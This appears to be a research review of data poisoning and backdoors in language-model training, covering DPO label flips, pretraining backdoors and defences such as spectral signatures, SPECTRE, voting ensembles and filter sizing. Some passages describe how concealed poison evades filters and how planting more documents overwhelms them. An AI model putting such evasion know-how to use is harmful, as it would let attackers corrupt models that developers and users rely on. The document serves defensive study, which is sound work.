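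The damage also did not completely reverse either version's preference for good answers over bad ones. On eight broad, open-ended questions, the medical version preferred the harmful answer in 17 per cent of pairs and the financial version in 37 per cent. On a standard benchmark, each lost only about 5 points overall.

The same data affected ordinary language models less. After DPO on the 1,000 pairs, the underlying Llama model assigned a higher probability to the harmful answer in 67 to 71 per cent of test pairs, up from 25 per cent. But none of its 800 answers to open-ended questions was misaligned.

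### How does poison compare with ordinary disagreement?

Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF tolerates some poisoned data because it already has to tolerate raters who often disagree. Raters also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts, counting a difference of at least 15 points as a conflict. The median rater's scores conflicted in more than half of these comparisons in one dataset, PRISM, and in about a third in another, PluriHarms. Some of these conflicts may be reasonable, since similar prompts can deserve different scores.

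These rates are many times larger than the 0.5 to 5 per cent of poison that corrupts a model, but ordinary disagreement and poison have different effects. Suppose ordinary disagreement amounts to 25 per cent random flips, which halves every preference's distance from 50 per cent. Another 5 per cent of random flips would reduce that distance only slightly more, to 45 per cent of its original size. But if the same 5 per cent all carried a trigger and no other examples did, every example with the trigger would be corrupted, however noisy the other labels were.

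Disagreement among raters can reduce the number of labels an attacker has to flip to reverse the majority view on a topic. If 95 per cent of the labels favour the safe answer, an attacker who flips only those labels has to change just over 45 per cent of all the topic's labels. If raters are split 60 to 40 in favour of the safe answer, just over 10 per cent is enough.

It is also unclear how much disagreement should count as contamination. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that the standard method assumes a single fixed preference and treats all disagreement as noise around it. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites evidence that disagreement on subjective tasks is often reproducible and reflects real differences in interpretation. If 30 per cent of raters consistently prefer blunt answers, their labels are not errors. Huber's model assumes one clean source, which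 may not exist for subjective tasks.

### What robust methods guarantee

If flips are random and their rate is known, a correction can remove their average effect. Write L(A, B) for the DPO loss when the label says that A is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

((1 − ε)L(A, B) − εL(B, A)) / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. But dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies random variation, fivefold when 40 per cent of labels are flipped. The correction offers little protection against a backdoor, where the flip rate is 100 per cent with the trigger and zero without it. When Fu and colleagues tried it, the average damage fell only from 30.0 to 28.6 points.

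Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat bad labels as rare outliers and estimate them along with the rewards during training. They prove that their method recovers the true rewards if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, bad labels could grow from 100 among 10,000 to 1,000 among a million, but they could not remain a constant 1 per cent of the dataset as it grows.

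*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) allows a constant fraction ε of the data to be corrupted, under Huber contamination. If the data cover all relevant situations well, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour grows almost in proportion to ε. Under a weaker assumption about coverage, the bound on the shortfall is of order ε^(1/4), so reducing contamination from 1 to 0.01 per cent lowers the bound only from 0.32 to 0.1, ignoring constants. Good coverage is hardest to achieve for rare topics, where a few bad labels also do the most harm.

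Other results show limits on what an attacker can do. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses DPO for a simplified model with fixed features. Flipping a label changes the slope of the total loss by a fixed amount, at most 2β, where β is a training setting. If the clean pairs together pull away from the attacker's target with strength G, the attacker must flip at least G/(2β) labels. For instance, if each of n pairs contributes 0.1β to that pull, the attacker must flip at least 5 per cent of the labels, however large n is. For attackers who add pairs instead, Yang and colleagues cite a proof in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the dataset.

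This may be consistent with the finding that a near-constant number of documents can plant a backdoor during pretraining, because clean pairs without the trigger may add nothing to G.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) base a defence on the same fixed effect. If at most K of N labels are flipped, the method discards the K pairs whose flips could change the slope most, whether or not their labels were flipped. The remaining error in the average slope is at most of order βK/N when K is well below N. The proof assumes a known upper limit K, parameters that stay within a bounded region, and fixed features, whereas a real language model's features change during training.

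In tests with 30 per cent of labels flipped, the method worked well when the attacker had flipped the most influential pairs. It cut the divergence from a cleanly trained model, which measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, from 0.155 to 0.018. Against a subtler attack, combining the method with a penalty on large parameter changes gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. At lower levels of corruption, discarding clean pairs and adding the penalty could do more harm than the attack.

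## Can robust statistics find or neutralise poisoned data?

A developer who suspects a dataset is poisoned can try to find and delete the bad examples, or train in a way that limits what a few bad examples can do. The filtering algorithm for means takes the first approach, but its guarantee doesn't cover backdoors. Any poison it misses can't move the mean far, so it is harmless to someone who only wants the mean. But a backdoor doesn't need to move the mean, so a few hundred missed documents could still plant one.

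### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, adapted the idea to image classifiers. Their defence works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the training images with one label, such as "bird", and record their activations at a late layer.
3. Subtract the mean activation and find the direction in which the activations vary most.
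4. Score each image by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
5. Delete the images with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images expected.
6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The method relies on what the first network has learned. If a picture of a plane is labelled "bird", only the trigger explains the label, so training strengthens the trigger's signal in the later layers. That signal was too weak to detect in the raw pixels.

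Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In most tests, the defence removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images, and the attack success rate fell to about the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake. In the worst case they list, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the success rate still fell from 74 to 2 per cent.

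Because the developer doesn't know which class is poisoned, a defence set up for 250 poisoned images deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images are clean, but accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

The method also has a guarantee. Suppose a fraction ε of a class is poisoned, and neither the clean nor the poisoned activations have a standard deviation above σ in any direction. The method then separates the two groups if their means are at least

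σ√(6/ε)

apart. This is 11 standard deviations at 5 per cent poison, 24 at 1 per cent and 77 at 0.1 per cent. The rarer the poison, the further it must lie from the clean data for the guarantee to apply.

### Rescaling the clean data

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) showed that small amounts of poisoned data can escape defences. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with pictures of trucks labelled "deer", using a single coloured pixel as the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence.

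| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the older defence made the backdoor stronger, because it deleted clean images and left the poison.

The direction of greatest variance can fail to reveal poison when clean activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose their variance is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and 2.5 per cent of the data is poison that lies 10 units from the clean mean along the second. The poison raises the variance along the second direction only to about 3.4, so the direction of greatest variance is still the first, along which the poison looks ordinary.

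SPECTRE rescales the activations so that the clean ones have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance in the first direction drops to 1 while the variance in the second stays at 3.4, so the poison stands out. This rescaling requires the covariance of the clean data, but only the contaminated data is available. The ordinary covariance includes the poison, so rescaling with it would shrink the variance in the second direction to 1 as well. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance, then ranks the images by quantum entropy scoring. In the test with 125 poisoned images, it caught 124, while a version with the ordinary covariance caught 51.

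The activations had 4,096 dimensions, and each class had only 5,000 images, far too few for a robust covariance estimate, so SPECTRE first reduces the data to a small number of directions. No fixed number worked for every attack. With 20 directions it missed all the poison in at least one case, and with 100 it caught as little as 4 per cent. When SPECTRE chose the number automatically for each dataset, it caught 98 per cent of the poison on average and never less than 87 per cent. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later gave a theoretical justification for this kind of filtering, though only in a simplified setting.

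### Text without labels

Both defences were built for labelled images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code, again one label at a time. Every attack it examined reached a 100 per cent success rate, even with 1 per cent of the data poisoned. Pretraining text, however, has no labels, which matters because sorting by label concentrates the poison. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 250 poisoned images were 0.5 per cent of the whole dataset but 5 per cent of their class.

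A filter that compared all the documents in a pretraining corpus at once would have no such help. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with as little as 0.00016 per cent poisoned data. At that share, the guarantee for spectral signatures would require the mean activations of clean and poisoned documents to be about 1,900 standard deviations apart, and real text is unlikely to produce activations that extreme. Sorting documents by topic or format would raise the share of poison in some groups, but the developer would have to guess which grouping brings the poisoned documents together.

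Fine-tuning data is easier to sort, but its small size also causes problems. When Anderson and colleagues applied quantum entropy scoring to the examples used to build steering vectors, it often found no outliers.

### Poison that resembles clean data

All these filters assume that poisoned and clean examples have different activations. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that this holds for six standard attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images. SPECTRE removed 96 to 100 per cent of the poisoned images and only 0.2 per cent of the clean ones.

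They then designed two attacks whose poisoned images had activations much closer to those of clean images. SPECTRE removed 7 per cent of the poison in one attack and none in the other. After retraining, the backdoors still worked 69 and 95 per cent of the time. Three other defences of the same type, including spectral signatures, removed at most 13 per cent of the poison.

Concealment has limits, though. One of the two attacks succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time before any defence, compared with 89 per cent for the standard attack it was based on. Concealment also weakened noticeably at about 1,000 poisoned images. Using less poison was not enough to hide a standard attack, since SPECTRE still caught 84 per cent of the poisoned images when there were only 50.

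Some difference between the two groups remained even in the concealed attacks, but Qi and colleagues could see it only because they knew which images were poisoned. They leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could remove it completely.

### A backdoor or a rare feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, raise a more basic objection. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained classifier more likely to answer "cat". The hats worked as a trigger even though every altered training image was a correctly labelled cat.

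An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. By most definitions, the tennis ball is a backdoor trigger, even though nobody tampered with the training data.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature. The same problem arises when each data point is a single number, because rare extreme values can come from the source itself or from contamination. Similarly, 300 documents might each contain an odd command followed by a page of symbols. They could be the manual for an obscure program or an attempt to make a model produce gibberish, and it may be impossible to tell which from the text alone.

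Every defence must therefore depend on some assumption about the poison. SPECTRE depends on poisoned examples producing distinctive activations. Other defences depend on the trigger being small, or on poisoned examples not helping the model classify clean ones. Attackers can violate each of these assumptions.

The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues propose instead is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be a model's average score on examples with some feature when its training set contains k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is

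g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more example. For a successful backdoor, g is low when there is no poison and high when all of it is present, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature turns out to be stronger, it would make an even better trigger, so the developer has at least as much reason to worry about it.

To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 networks for each attack, most of them on a random half of CIFAR-10. They used these networks to estimate how much each training image affected the predictions for the others. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another and usually removed the top-scoring 10 per cent of the data.

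In eight attacks, the new method restored accuracy on triggered images to 83 to 85 per cent, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. SPECTRE, which had done very well in other tests, reached only 20 per cent on triggered images in one attack and 81 per cent at best. A method that assumes poisoned data doesn't help a model with clean data did slightly better than the new one in six of the eight attacks, but reached only 71 per cent in another. Training 100,000 copies of a large language model would also be infeasible.

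### Taking a vote

Developers can defend against poisoned data without identifying it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding an example can't move any of the others. The models then vote on how to classify each new input, and the answer with the most votes is chosen.

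Suppose 700 of 1,000 models answer "safe" and 300 answer "harmful". Adding one poisoned example affects one part of the data, so it changes at most one vote. After 199 poisoned examples, the result is at worst 501 to 499 and the answer is still "safe", but a 200th could produce a tie.

This guarantee covers a number of examples rather than a share of the dataset, so the 199 examples could be 2 per cent of a dataset of 10,000 or 0.00002 per cent of a billion. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may end up in a different part. The guarantee holds whatever the examples contain and however well they are hidden. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting protects against backdoors too, provided that the trigger doesn't already work on a model trained on clean data. The tennis ball does,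 so voting would not stop it.

The method is less accurate because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The table shows how many changes to the training data Levine and Feizi could guarantee protection against for at least half of the test images. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
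| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 1,000 | 50 | 89.0% | 392 |

Fifty examples are enough to learn digits but not CIFAR-10. An ordinary network classifies about 92 per cent of CIFAR-10 correctly, so a guarantee against nine changes lowers accuracy by more than 20 points. Using more models made the results worse, because the models became too inaccurate to agree.

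In the last row, the attacker can change labels but not images. All the models could therefore share features learned from the full set of images without using the labels, and each model needed its 50 labels only for the final step.

Rare features are a problem here too, because voting reduces accuracy on them. If a feature appears in 30 training images, at most 30 of 1,000 models are trained on it, and the rest outvote them. Voting therefore suppresses a rare breed of dog as readily as a backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues say this is why such guarantees cover only small numbers of poisoned examples unless the developer accepts a large loss of accuracy.

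### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) suggest in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that a cleverer defence could not do much better than voting. They conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. For instance, if a task takes 1,000 examples to learn, a dataset of a million would withstand at most about 1,000 poisoned ones, ignoring constant factors.

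Intuitively, if a model needs n examples to learn and one example in n is bad, a sample of the minimum size contains one bad example on average. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data comes close to this limit. For instance, a million examples could be split among 1,000 models, with 1,000 examples each. If nearly all the models agreed, the vote would withstand almost 500 changes to the data.

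Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the conjecture for several simple tasks. One is memorising m unrelated facts, where a learner needs about m random examples to have a good chance of seeing a given fact. In a dataset of N examples, that fact appears about N/m times, and an attacker can override it by corrupting about as many examples. This matches the calculation in which an ideal model switches to the false answer when the local share of poison reaches about 50 per cent.

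The conjecture applies to one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate how effective attacks are when they are meant to damage a model's answers in general, because the poison that changes one answer may not change another.

The conjectured limit N/n grows with the dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents for every dataset size. These findings are compatible with the conjecture because it concerns the best possible defence, while they used ordinary training. A developer who uses voting has to add models in proportion to the data to withstand a fixed share of poison.

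The conjecture also suggests that voting would improve with models that need fewer examples to learn. Wang, Levine and Feizi used altered copies of the training images to double the number of changes that voting is guaranteed to withstand on CIFAR-10, and to triple it on a set of traffic signs, without losing accuracy.

### Voting on each word

Pretrained language models can learn a new task from relatively few examples, so they should still fine-tune well when the data is split among several models that vote. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned a separate model on each part of the data and had the models vote on every token.

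Text generation needs a different guarantee from classification, because many changes to an answer are harmless. Suppose that 40 of 100 models vote to begin an answer with "You", 35 with "To" and 5 with a dangerous command, and the other 20 votes are scattered. An attacker could replace "You" with "To" by changing three votes, which would hardly matter. Making the command win would take 22 or 23 changed votes, depending on how the system breaks ties, because the command has to overtake both leading words. Ghitu and Wicker give an algorithm that calculates how many votes must change for a harmful word to win, and extend it to whole phrases, where changing an early word can affect all the later ones.

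A defence in which many models vote on each token could guarantee some of an agent's tool calls against an attacker who modifies up to 0.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data. For preference training, it guaranteed that the first eight tokens of an answer would not change. In tests with actual backdoors, voting cut the attack success rate from between 40 and 48 per cent to below 6 per cent. The main drawback is that running so many models for every token is slow.

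Such guarantees are pessimistic because they assume that one bad example completely controls a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the models' internals to calculate the most harm that wrong labels could do.

For backdoors planted in pretraining, a vote might withstand many more poisoned documents than its guarantee covers. With 11 models, the guarantee covers at most five. But if each model needs about 250 poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attacker has to get that many into the training data of at least six models. That takes about 1,500 documents if the attacker can choose which model's data each one goes into, and about 2,750 if the documents spread evenly. The finding that makes large datasets vulnerable would then help the defender, because each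 model would need its own set of poisoned documents. But each model would train on only an eleventh of the text, which few developers would accept.

### How good would a filter have to be?

Filtering is therefore still the more practical option for pretraining data. Suppose an attacker plants 25,000 documents in a corpus of a billion, or 0.0025 per cent, and 250 are enough for a backdoor. A filter must catch more than 99 per cent of the planted documents to leave fewer than 250. To leave only 100, the number that failed to plant a reliable backdoor, it must catch 99.6 per cent. SPECTRE's lowest catch rate against the six standard attacks, 96.4 per cent, would leave 900.

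If an attacker plants K documents and m are enough to poison the model, the filter has to catch more than a fraction 1 − m/K of them. When m is 250, the filter has to catch more than 90 per cent of 2,500 planted documents, or more than 99.9 per cent of 250,000. An attacker who can add documents easily can therefore get past a good filter by planting more of them, although many similar documents are also easier to notice.

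A filter that sensitive will also flag clean documents. The table assumes that it catches 99 per cent of the 25,000.

| Clean documents flagged by mistake | Clean documents lost | Share of flagged documents that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 0.25% |
| 0.2% | 2 million | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 20% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 71% |

The second row uses the rate at which SPECTRE deleted clean images in the standard attacks. Even at that rate, about 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be clean.

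Losing 1 per cent of a corpus to an outlier filter can matter, even though developers already discard most of what web crawlers collect, because the filter mostly removes unusual text, such as documents in rare languages or on specialised subjects. If a language has a million documents in the corpus, a filter that wrongly flags 10 million could remove nearly all of them without affecting the average quality of the data. Checking all 10 million by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about 80 years of full-time work.

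These figures are calculated for each document separately, but documents from one attack are likely to resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or almost none, as SPECTRE did with the standard and concealed attacks respectively. Two filters that each catch 90 per cent would together catch 99 per cent if their misses were independent, but fewer if they tended to miss the same documents.

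The resemblance can also help the defender. A filter with a 1 per cent chance of catching each of 250 poisoned documents has a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one. An investigator who recognises that document as poison could then find the others by searching for the same trigger phrase. But the investigator would first have to pick it out from the false alarms, and the search would not work for planted opinions or false claims that share no distinctive wording.
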